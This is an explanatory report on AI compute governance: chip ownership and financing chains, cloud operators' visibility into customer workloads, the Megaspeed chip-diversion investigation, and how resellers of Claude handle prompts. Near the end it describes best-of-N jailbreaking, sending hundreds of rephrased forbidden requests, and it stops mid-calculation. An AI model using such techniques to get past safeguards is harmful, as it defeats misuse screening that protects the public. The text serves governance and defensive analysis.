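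OpenAI and Anthropic together use about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, almost none of which they own. Google looks smaller when chips are counted by use rather than ownership. It owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, but about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs products such as recommendation systems. DeepMind may well have had less computing power than OpenAI, though the uncertainty intervals overlap too much to be sure.

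The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That conclusion depends on how long chips take to install. Makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the medians in the table add up to 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, and the share rises to 51%.

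Even "use" is ambiguous when a cloud company sells answers from another company's model. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for customers of its Azure cloud, and Epoch AI thinks counting those chips might raise OpenAI's total by about 25%. OpenAI receives some of the revenue but doesn't control the machines. If a bank uses the service, Microsoft runs the model and may own the chips, OpenAI designed the model, and the bank is the end user. Counting chips by owner is better for identifying who could switch them off, and counting them by user is better for identifying who decides which large models to train, but neither count identifies the bank.

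### From a Louisiana building to Anthropic

Contracts for a data centre in Louisiana show how these roles fit together. In December 2025, Hut 8 (2025), which owns the River Bend campus and also mines Bitcoin, announced that it had leased 245 megawatts of capacity there to Fluidstack, a cloud company, for 15 years and $7.0 billion. Fluidstack will operate the cluster, and Anthropic is the main AI customer, according to Quartr's *Hut 8 (HUT) Partnership summary* (2025). Google guarantees Fluidstack's rent. The site is still under construction, and the first hall is due to open in the second quarter of 2027.

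Hut 8 will have custody of the building. Fluidstack will have administrator access to the cluster and decide, within its contracts, who can use it. Anthropic will decide which models to train or run there. The project also depends on a guarantee from Google, which gives Google no access to the machines. According to Hut 8's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2025), the guarantee covers all the rent and certain other payments under the lease, whose formal tenant is a Fluidstack subsidiary.

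Lenders have a claim on the project too. In April 2026 a Hut 8 subsidiary borrowed $3.25 billion by selling secured bonds due in 2042, according to Hut 8's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Hut 8 (2026) described the financing as "without recourse to Hut 8", which means bondholders can't pursue the parent company for the debt. Wilmington Trust represents the bondholders and acts as collateral agent, the party that enforces their claims on pledged assets.

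What happens if somebody stops paying depends on who it is:

1. If Fluidstack misses its rent, Google has to cover it. Hut 8's subsidiary can then keep paying the bondholders, who have little reason to intervene.
2. If a default ends the lease, the subsidiary may have to offer to buy back the bonds at face value.
3. If the subsidiary defaults on the bonds, Wilmington Trust can enforce the bondholders' claims on the pledged assets, which could put the data centre under new control.

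The bondholders have some influence even if everyone pays, because the bond terms limit the subsidiary's freedom to sell assets or change the lease or Google's guarantee. Hut 8 therefore can't freely rewrite the deal with its tenant, although it owns the building.

This does not necessarily give the bondholders any chips. The subsidiary is using the money for the data centre and its electrical substation, and Hut 8 mentions no claim on the tenant's computers in its account of the bonds. Whoever took over the building could still make the chips useless by cutting off the power, unless an agreement protected the tenant.

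TeraWulf, which also hosts Fluidstack, has agreements of that kind. Its site has a longer chain of leases, from Somerset to Brookings, then to TeraWulf's subsidiary Akela, then to Fluidstack. All four companies signed what TeraWulf calls a recognition and non-disturbance agreement. Such agreements generally let the company at the bottom of the chain stay if a lease above it fails. Google guaranteed $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations and received warrants, which are rights to buy shares, for about 14% of TeraWulf, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack*. Google also sought the option to take over Fluidstack's lease, which would turn it from a guarantor into a tenant.

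TeraWulf also reported agreements that give fallback rights to certain other companies, which provide property for use at the site. These companies can remedy a default by Fluidstack, for example by paying what it owes, and in some circumstances can take over its leases. If the property includes chips, their owner could keep them running in the same building after Fluidstack had gone.

### When the chips are the collateral

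Lenders can get a more direct claim on chips when a neocloud borrows to buy them. The neocloud usually sets up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, to hold the chips and the customer contracts, and manages it day to day. If the neocloud defaults, the lenders and investors can take control of that company and collect what its customers pay, according to Burch and Margulies.

The lenders mostly want the contracts, because a multi-year contract with a rich customer provides predictable income, while chips lose value too quickly to be good collateral for a long loan. After a default, a lender therefore has good reason to keep the customers and leave the machines where they are. Control over the chips could pass to a group of investors without anyone moving a server or any customer noticing.

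Lenders may also know more about a neocloud's customers than the chip maker does. They practise what Burch and Margulies call "look-through credit", looking past the neocloud to the finances of the company buying its capacity. A bank might therefore know of a customer that NVIDIA has never heard of. But the bank wants to know whether that customer can pay, not what it will do with the chips, and the customer may itself be a reseller.

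The public often learns less than the lenders do. Hut 8's press release on River Bend named the tenant, guarantor, banks, engineers and electricity supplier, but not Anthropic. When Hut 8 signed a Texas lease worth at least $9.8 billion in May 2026, it declined to name even the tenant, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). Ionic Digital, another Bitcoin company, named the neocloud Nscale as the tenant of a 234-megawatt site, but Davis Polk's *Ionic Digital $2 billion lease agreement for hyperscale data center with Nscale* identifies Nscale's customers only as "global technology platforms".

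### What a cloud company can infer

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud operators can estimate how much computing power a customer uses, and whether the work is large-scale training or inference (running a trained model), without reading the work itself. They base this on privacy policies, earlier experiments and interviews with six cloud companies.

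The amount is the easier of the two. An operator knows from its bills how many chips a customer had and for how long, which gives an estimate:

operations performed = number of chips × peak speed × time × share of peak speed achieved

If a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, the customer can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. If the chips averaged 40% of their peak speed, the total was about 10^25. That is a tenth of the level at which a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report a training run. The operator can improve the estimate by measuring power use or reading the chips' performance counters. But the total alone doesn't show whether the customer trained one large model or a hundred small ones.

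The operator looks at the pattern of activity to tell training from inference. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate. The machines would exchange data with each other in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. An inference service that answers users' questions needs continuous traffic in and out and is usually busier at some hours than at others.

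Experiments suggest that software can recognise such patterns. In one, classifiers were 95% accurate at telling apart AI jobs that used ten different model designs. Heim and colleagues warn that such results may not carry over to commercial data centres, because researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves on a small range of hardware. Even 95% accuracy might not be enough. If an operator has 1,000 large jobs and ten are training runs that it must report, a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 50 others.

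The patterns also change as AI methods change. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model produces huge numbers of answers during training, so parts of a training run can look like inference. Heim and colleagues expected that operators would have to keep updating their classifiers.

Epoch AI's 2026 estimates show that the accounting half of this approach can give rough results with even less information. Epoch AI has no access to OpenAI's machines, but it can estimate their computing power from disclosed electrical capacity, with a 90% interval whose top is about 1.75 times its bottom. An operator with exact records of its chips should do much better. Electrical capacity doesn't show what the chips were doing, so Epoch AI needed separately reported figures to conclude that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing power about evenly between research and serving users.

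Operators tend to be surer of how much computing a customer used than of who the customer is. Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find it very hard or impossible to falsify the technical records behind a bill, but could fake much of the information that identifies them. An operator also can't normally tell which data a customer used, which model it ran or whether it tested the model for safety. To find out, the operator would need to see the customer's code or data, which cloud companies promise not to inspect except in narrow circumstances.

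A customer can also try to disguise its work. It might run its chips less efficiently to change the usage pattern, but this gets expensive when a training run costs tens of millions of dollars. Or it might divide the work among several cloud companies to stay below the reporting threshold at each one. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult for the largest models. Each new generation has needed about ten times as much computing power as the last, so a developer might need more than ten suppliers to stay below a well-chosen threshold.

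Heim and colleagues say that an operator can fairly easily spot one customer's training run spread across its own data centres, because it holds all the records. Resale makes this harder. If the customer rents through three resellers, the operator has the technical records under three different names. Each reseller knows its own customer's name but may not have the technical records. The operator and resellers would have to share information to see that it was one training run.

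### Encryption that the operator cannot remove

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it. An operator that controls the hypervisor could then read the data from memory. Confidential computing prevents this with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps the operator's software out. NVIDIA's H100 has one, as do recent data-centre processors from AMD and Intel.

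The customer typically first uses attestation, the kind of signed check that NVIDIA runs on its chips, to verify that the protected environment is genuine and running the right software. The customer releases the key that decrypts its data only after this check passes. The key works inside the protected environment, and the operator never receives it.

The operator can no longer see the code and data, but it can still turn the machine off and see billing records, power use and the volume of network traffic. It can still estimate the amount of computing and often make a reasonable guess at the type. It might lose some of the finer measurements, however. Heim and colleagues note that certain technical records can expose details of a customer's data, which gives designers a reason to hide those records too.

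Confidential computing mainly changes the kind of promise a cloud company makes. A customer otherwise has to trust the company not to look at its data, and a court or government may be able to make the company look. With confidential computing, the company may have nothing readable to hand over. This protects a criminal's data as well as it protects a hospital's records or a developer's model weights.

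Heim and colleagues also see a way to use the technology for oversight. A customer could prove a chosen fact about its work, such as that it ran a particular safety test or left out a particular dataset, while keeping everything else secret. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use. The methods also need the customer's cooperation, so a cloud company or regulator would have to make such proofs a condition of service to get them from an unwilling customer.

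### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In 2025 Microsoft had to work out what Israel's Ministry of Defense was doing on its cloud without looking at the ministry's data. It had trouble doing so even though the ministry bought directly from Microsoft, which meant Microsoft didn't have to identify a customer behind a reseller.

In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) reported that an internal review and fact-finding by an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken its terms of service. The work included interviewing dozens of employees and assessing documents. Microsoft acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on government cloud systems supplied by other companies.

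On 6 August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in a joint investigation that an Israeli military surveillance agency had stored large volumes of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025). eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report* identified the agency as Unit 8200 and added that it kept the recordings in a closed-off part of Azure and used AI to analyse them. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

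The investigators used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and didn't open the ministry's files. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that by 25 September the investigators had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

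Records like these can show that a customer stores an unusual amount of data and uses AI services, but not that the data consists of intercepted phone calls. Microsoft had to learn that from people who knew what the data was. Smith credited the Guardian's outside sources with "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". He cited a promise to customers rather than encryption, so Microsoft's lack of knowledge was at least partly a choice, though one that most of its customers would want it to make.

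Microsoft probably also learned from the reporting where to look. The May review had found no violation, but the August allegations concerned a particular unit and kind of data. A cloud company with millions of customers can't treat every large storage bill as suspicious. Still, Microsoft could have asked more questions before selling to a military intelligence agency, and it wouldn't have needed to read any files to do so.

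Microsoft did not need a court order to act. It disabled specified subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. This is the account-level enforcement that Heim and colleagues consider highly feasible. It was selective, since Microsoft kept supplying other services to the ministry and continued its cybersecurity work in Israel.

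Microsoft could not stop the surveillance itself. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* cites press reports that the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud. Microsoft's later changes deal mainly with learning about problems sooner. It is strengthening its reviews before it signs national-security contracts and reconsidering how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries. It has also given employees an anonymous channel for reporting concerns about how customers use its technology.

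## Who owned, financed and used Megaspeed's chips

Megaspeed International, a neocloud based in Singapore, bought about $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware, more than any other company in Southeast Asia. It rented much of the computing power to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud group, according to Bloomberg reporting in Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling*. US officials have been trying since 2024 to find out whether any of the chips ended up in China. Outsiders can see more of who owned, financed and used these chips than they usually can, through company filings, customs records and Megaspeed's internal documents.

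### The server seller in California

The New York Times found in Malaysian import records that most of Megaspeed's first $2 billion of hardware came from Aivres Systems, a California server builder, rather than directly from NVIDIA, according to *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), World Trade Scanner's reprint of the investigation. Aivres would have owned and had custody of the chips from when it bought them until it sold the finished servers. CBS News later found that Aivres had exported at least $5.6 billion of chips to two companies in Malaysia, one of them Megaspeed, between April 2024 and February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*.

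Aivres used to be called Inspur, like the large Chinese server maker behind it. The Chinese company's stake in Aivres is less clear. WireScreen, a corporate-records service, describes Aivres as Inspur's US subsidiary. The Wall Street Journal reported that Inspur owns one-third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up*. Whether a one-third stake brings control depends on who holds the rest.

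In 2023 the US Commerce Department put Inspur on its Entity List, a blacklist of companies that can't receive American goods without a licence. In March 2025 it added six Inspur subsidiaries. Freifeld and Shepardson reported in *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export restrictions list* that five were in China and one was in Taiwan, so Aivres was not among them. Legal experts told The New York Times that Aivres could buy NVIDIA's chips freely because it is based in California and records its sales as a US company.

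NVIDIA could therefore lawfully sell to Aivres, although an affiliated company was blacklisted. In late November 2026, NVIDIA's website still listed Aivres as an "elite" partner. By 1 December, NVIDIA said it was completing its due diligence on Aivres and had no plans to sell to it, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, which draws on Reuters. Neither Aivres nor Inspur responded to Reuters.

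### The buyer in Singapore and its Malaysian subsidiary

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company whose owners include China's central government and several local governments. In 2023 Alice Huang, who became Megaspeed's managing director, helped split Megaspeed off from 7Road. She owned it briefly through the British Virgin Islands and sold it that November to Swiftdata, a little-known Singapore company.

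The sale mattered because NVIDIA could not legally have supplied Megaspeed if Megaspeed had still been a Chinese subsidiary. NVIDIA said its compliance team had looked into Megaspeed and found that a company based outside China owned all of it, "with no China shareholders".

Nobody has publicly disproved that conclusion, but little evidence supports it beyond the company register. Reporters who visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026 found what seemed to be an interior design firm, whose co-founder denied knowing Swiftdata or Megaspeed (The Straits Times, *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S'pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, 2026). C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* calls Alice Huang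 the controlling shareholder, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 sale unless she has an interest in Swiftdata.

Most of the chips went to two Megaspeed subsidiaries, Speedmatrix in Malaysia and PT Megaspeed International in Indonesia. Malaysia's trade ministry describes Speedmatrix as a data centre tenant that can bring its own servers and chips into the country but cannot export them, according to AFP reporting in The New Indian Express. So Speedmatrix owned the machines and had day-to-day custody of them, while its landlords controlled the buildings. One site was probably Sedenak Tech Park, in the southern state of Johor. What the landlords knew about Speedmatrix's customers is not public.

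### Alibaba's prepayments and its claim on the equipment

Alibaba dealt with Megaspeed through Apex Enterprise Solutions, a subsidiary incorporated in Singapore in July 2023. Apex and Megaspeed made a service agreement dated 8 January 2024. The Singapore filings don't give the agreement's purpose, but a person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that it was for renting AI computing power.

On 18 June 2024 Apex prepaid up to $474 million, and Megaspeed offered its shares in Speedmatrix as collateral. In an agreement dated the same day, Speedmatrix pledged computer and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights to Apex. The Straits Times found that this pledge was still active on 11 November 2026. The Financial Times reported that the pledge covered Speedmatrix's entire business.

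Megaspeed's first recorded imports came within days of the prepayment. Indonesian customs recorded 60 servers with NVIDIA's H200 chips on 12 June, and 30 servers with H800 chips entered Malaysia on 21 June. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains that the H800 is a slower chip that NVIDIA made specially for China until the US restricted it too in late 2023.

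A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Apex later paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for capacity in Southeast Asia, and received a pledge over some of their assets. Reuters also reviewed Megaspeed's internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, covering $13.3 billion in contracts. Two entries involving Apex changed an existing agreement to supply computing power. One recorded a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and the other recorded a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips.

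The two entries work out at almost the same amount per system:

$2.12 billion / 615 ≈ $3.45 million

$1.52 billion / 440 ≈ $3.45 million

If the systems were of the same kind, the "deposit" was about equal to the full price of the order. Alibaba may therefore have been paying for most or all of the hardware in advance, although the public accounts of these records don't settle whether it was.

Culper Research, a short-seller that stood to profit if NVIDIA's share price fell, had alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to finance Megaspeed's purchases. The later reports support the size of the payments but don't show that the arrangement was improper. The person close to Alibaba said that neoclouds normally wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy chips, and that the prepayment worked as a deposit. But Megaspeed has never disclosed where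 it got the money for its purchases, which came to more than a thousand times its cash balance in the year it was founded.

The pledge also suggests that Apex did not own Speedmatrix's machines, since a company does not need a claim on equipment it already owns. Apex would have gained a right to them only if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. CNA reports that Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of 2024, though these could include customers' deposits as well as machines.

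| Company | What it held | Evidence | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Title until its sale, then influence over new supply | NVIDIA's statements in World Trade Scanner | Documented |
| Aivres | Title and custody until delivery | Import records in World Trade Scanner | Documented for most early Malaysian shipments; the size of Inspur's stake is unclear |
| Megaspeed and its owner, Swiftdata | Control of Speedmatrix through shares | Company filings in The Straits Times | Documented; the people behind Swiftdata are not |
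| Speedmatrix | Title and custody of the machines in Malaysia | The trade ministry's account in The New Indian Express; the pledge to Apex | Strong, but no public record lists each chip |
| Data-centre landlords | Custody of the buildings | The ministry's description of Speedmatrix as a tenant | Documented in outline |
| Apex | Financing rights over shares and equipment | Filings in Hindustan Times and The Straits Times | Pledge documented; the $4.2 billion comes from an unnamed person |
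| Alibaba | Use of much of the capacity | Press reports and a person close to Alibaba | Widely reported; the end users remain unknown |

### Who looked, and what they found

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring for diverted chips turned up suspicious activity. That September, one of its export-control officials visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia and found NVIDIA products still in their boxes. Officials worried that Megaspeed might ship them elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence. They shared their concerns with Singapore, Malaysia and NVIDIA, according to Sky News Arabia's summary of the New York Times investigation.

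In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked NVIDIA for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. This chronology comes from a joint statement the two departments issued in November 2026. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the statement gives no reason for NVIDIA's decision and announces no charges.

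In October 2025, four months after it had stopped selling to Megaspeed, NVIDIA said publicly that its staff had just visited the company again, found no evidence of diversion and confirmed that it was running "a small commercial cloud". NVIDIA may have stopped the sales as a precaution, without proof against Megaspeed, but readers could not have told from the statement that it had stopped them.

The same month, Singapore's police confirmed that they were investigating Megaspeed over suspected breaches of domestic law. Singapore later complained that it had received only "limited" help from the US government with its own inquiry into chip deals.

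In December 2025 Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's imports with what visitors had seen. Customs records covered 136,000 GPUs, and more than half of the hardware was from the Blackwell line, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). NVIDIA's teams had seen only a few thousand Blackwell chips in Megaspeed's data centres. An NVIDIA official said the company had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the warehouse stock accounted for the difference. In mid-December NVIDIA said it had identified "substantially" all the products.

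Rushed buying could innocently explain part of the gap. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a US permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start, and in its hurry it may well have bought more chips than it had room for. But most of the Blackwell chips had been in the region for over six months by the time Bloomberg reported, a long time to leave such expensive machines idle. Malaysia's trade ministry saw no clear evidence of violations at that point.

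The "no sell" decision did not clearly stop the supply. In a letter asking Commerce to investigate, Senator Cotton's office (2025) repeated a report that Megaspeed had stopped ordering from NVIDIA in the summer of 2025. But another batch of Blackwell chips arrived that November, and the trade database Sayari lists a shipment of an NVIDIA component reaching Speedmatrix on 18 November. According to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that Megaspeed had kept buying chips after NVIDIA listed it, and asked whether the restriction covered its subsidiaries. Some of the later arrivals may have been old orders, or stock that suppliers had already bought.

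Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that the Commerce Department had not blacklisted Megaspeed, and Senator Maria Cantwell wrote that the department had delayed despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

On 23 November Commerce added seven companies to the Entity List: Megaspeed, its owner Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, the Indonesian and Thai subsidiaries, Apex, and MSFusion, a company planning a data centre in Johor. It cited a "significant risk" of involvement in activities contrary to US interests, according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*. No court or agency had announced a finding that Megaspeed had broken the law, and prosecutors had not charged it.

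Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. On 12 November it said it had hired a US law firm to carry out a census of its GPUs. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous", said Apex had "never diverted" restricted chips, and promised to challenge the listing. NVIDIA says it is cooperating with congressional investigations.

Commerce will normally refuse licences to send or transfer American chips to the seven companies, but the companies keep the chips they already have. The listing also weakens Apex's security over Speedmatrix's restricted machines, because Apex would now need a licence to take them over and is unlikely to get one.

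### Moved to China, or used from China

Public discussion of Megaspeed often treats two allegations as one. The first is that someone took chips to China, which required a US licence. The second is that Chinese companies remotely used chips that stayed in Southeast Asia, which US rules broadly allowed until November 2026.

The same confusion affects another Aivres deal, the sale of 32 server racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. PC Gamer, retelling the Wall Street Journal's account, wrote that the racks ended up in China. But it also reported that Indosat bought them after securing the Shanghai start-up INF Tech as a client, and that export lawyers thought the arrangement complied with US rules. Those details fit INF Tech renting the servers in Indonesia much better than the racks being shipped to Shanghai.

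The evidence that Megaspeed's chips were used remotely is fairly strong. Apex had a service agreement and made large deposits, and both Bloomberg and the Financial Times named Alibaba as a major customer. Alibaba's statement that Apex never diverted chips doesn't contradict this, because it addresses only the allegation of diversion.

However, the customer isn't necessarily the end user. According to Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell's $3.6 billion deals*, Reuters' documents don't identify who ultimately used the computing power or establish that anyone reached it from China. Alibaba runs an international cloud business from Singapore and owns Lazada, a shopping company in Southeast Asia, so some of the capacity could have served customers there.

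The financing matters to whether Megaspeed's remote service was legal. The New York Times reported that serving Chinese customers remotely was not necessarily illegal, but could be if Megaspeed was acting on behalf of a Chinese company. It is unclear whether Megaspeed was a cloud company with one very large customer or a purchasing agent for Alibaba. Its registered ownership, the refundable deposit and the pledge suggest it was a cloud company, but the size of the prepayments and the lack of any other visible source of money suggest it was an agent. Apex's accounts describe its business as "providing procurement activities", which could mean buying either computing time or computers.

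Until the end of November 2026, the evidence that chips moved to China was mostly circumstantial. It included the boxes, the gap in the numbers, and a 2024 investor presentation in which Megaspeed boasted of a large computing cluster in an unnamed "specific area". A Chinese company with the same branding as Megaspeed had also advertised jobs near a Shanghai site for work on restricted GPUs.

On 27 November Bloomberg reported that a server rack with 72 Blackwell chips was at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack, traced the serial numbers to a shipment it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The customer had promised in writing not to divert the equipment. Gigabyte said it didn't know how the rack had reached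 Shanghai.

This is much better evidence that somebody diverted restricted chips, but it doesn't show that Megaspeed did. Gigabyte would not name the customer or say whether Megaspeed was a customer. Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025, before Gigabyte shipped the rack. And 72 chips are about one in every 1,900 that Megaspeed imported, so even a proven link would leave most of the gap unexplained.

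Malaysia's response shows that a government in the chain may know little about who buys the chips. On 30 November its trade minister urged NVIDIA to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its records of checks on them, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The government also acknowledged that it had no specific law to stop physical re-exports of chips, so the ministry's statement that Speedmatrix cannot export them is less reassuring.

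### What the companies hid and what they had to file

By the definition of depth used here, the chain from NVIDIA to Alibaba was short, with only three independent organisations between them: Aivres, the Megaspeed group and a data-centre landlord. But the arrangement involved at least seven legal entities, because Megaspeed divided its business among Speedmatrix, Megaspeed International and Swiftdata, and Alibaba held Apex through a Cayman Islands company.

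Some of these entities made the chain easier to trace. Because Megaspeed and Alibaba were separate companies, Apex wanted security for its money, and the resulting pledge filings recorded the date, the parties and the kind of assets. Other filings connected Apex to Alibaba. Borrowing also left records of the chips in Shanghai. Reuters found up to $270 million of AI computing equipment in Chinese central bank records of financing by companies linked to Alice Huang, and much of it was listed at the data centre where Bloomberg located the Gigabyte rack.

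Filings were less clear on ownership. Megaspeed's 2024 accounts list MSFusion as a subsidiary, while AFP found records of a Cayman Islands owner. The records may differ simply because MSFusion changed hands after 2024. MSFusion denies any "equity relationship" with Megaspeed, though the two share a director, and MSFusion has the same company secretary and registered address as Speedmatrix. Swiftdata, a single company with an uninformative address, obscured more than MSFusion did.

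The chips would have been hard to locate however many companies were involved. Customs records show what entered Malaysia and Indonesia, and financial accounts give its value, but neither shows where a server went after it left the port. NVIDIA, Gigabyte and Megaspeed each had some of the serial numbers or delivery records needed to trace the servers. Gigabyte traced its rack only after Bloomberg had found the serial numbers in Chinese documents.

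## Authorised resale of model access

A company that rented Megaspeed's machines could run any software it had a copy of. It would not have had a copy of Claude, a family of models from the American developer Anthropic, because Anthropic keeps the weights private. To use a proprietary model like Claude, a customer has to buy access from the developer or an authorised reseller.

The developer has a contract with each authorised seller, so it knows who the seller is. How much it knows about the seller's customers depends on who runs the model and who holds the customers' accounts.

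### One request by three routes

Suppose a law firm wants Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, to summarise a contract.

If the firm buys directly, Anthropic runs the model, receives the text and screens it for misuse. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, it keeps the prompt and answer for at least 30 days and then deletes them, unless it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it to keep them. Its employees can't normally read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can see what automated systems flag, and a tamper-proof log records each viewing, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The firm has accepted Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic can close its account. OpenAI keeps direct customers' text for up to 30 days by default.

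The firm could instead use Amazon Bedrock, the model platform of Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS, it copies each developer's model into an account that the developer can't enter, so the developer doesn't see prompts or logs. For Fable 5.2, AWS keeps the text for up to 30 days and its staff may review it, but it doesn't share the text with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention*. AWS can ask a customer to explain suspicious activity, and can suspend a customer that breaks the rules or doesn't reply. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* also makes customers responsible for what their own end users do.

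Bedrock's data retention rules vary by model. AWS keeps no text from older Claude models such as Opus 4.8, and for OpenAI's proprietary models it keeps only traffic its filters flag.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days and could have people review them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) noted that text from every earlier model had stayed within AWS. AWS now calls the sharing setting "legacy" and no longer shares text with any model developer. Anthropic still makes human review a condition of access to its newest Claude models, but AWS does the reviewing.

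On Microsoft Foundry, Claude can run in Microsoft's Azure cloud, but Anthropic operates it and is the "data processor", the company that handles the text on the customer's behalf, according to Microsoft. Microsoft manages the connection and the customer's identity. Even when Claude runs on Azure, automatic safeguards can send flagged text to Anthropic's safety team, InfoQ (2026) reported. Customers can also choose a version that Anthropic hosts itself, according to Tech Monitor.

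OpenAI's models on Foundry work more like Claude on Bedrock. Microsoft hosts them, and they don't interact with any service OpenAI runs. A customer that switches from an OpenAI model to Claude within Foundry therefore changes which company processes its text.

Google's equivalent, Agent Platform, keeps the stored text in Google's cloud. AWS also sells Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the stored text as it does for direct customers. So knowing that a company uses Claude through AWS isn't enough to tell who can read its prompts.

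The third route is a router such as OpenRouter. If OpenRouter uses its own account with the model's host, the host sees the law firm's text but may know only OpenRouter as its customer. OpenRouter knows which account sent the request but does not store the text by default. If the host later finds something alarming in its logs, the two companies may therefore have to match their records to find the sender.

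The table shows the usual arrangement for a request to Fable 5.2.

| | Direct from Anthropic | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry | OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the weights | Anthropic | AWS, using its own copy | Anthropic, on Azure or its own service | The host that receives the request |
| Who handles the prompt | Anthropic | AWS | Anthropic, through Microsoft's connection | OpenRouter, then the host |
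| How long the text stays stored | At least 30 days | Up to 30 days, within AWS | At least 30 days | OpenRouter stores none by default; the host follows its own rules |
| Who screens for misuse | Anthropic | AWS, alongside Anthropic's real-time filters | Anthropic | OpenRouter for child abuse material, the host for other misuse |
| Whose terms apply | Anthropic's | AWS's and Anthropic's | Microsoft's for the platform, Anthropic's for the text | OpenRouter's, along with the host's and Anthropic's rules |
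| Who can suspend the user | Anthropic | AWS | Microsoft for the account, Anthropic for its own service | OpenRouter; the host can suspend OpenRouter |

### Agreements not to keep the text

Many business customers want zero data retention, an agreement that whoever runs the model will not store prompts or answers after processing a request. A law firm, for example, may have promised its clients that no outsider will keep their documents. Microsoft, one of Anthropic's resellers, restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 because of the 30-day rule while offering the model to customers, according to The Free Press Journal.

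The company running the model can still check each request as it arrives, refuse it, and note that an account has set off a filter. But it gives up the text it would need to compare many requests, and some misuse is hard to recognise without comparing them.

One example is "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get through. Suppose each version has an independent 1% chance of success. After 300 attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success is:

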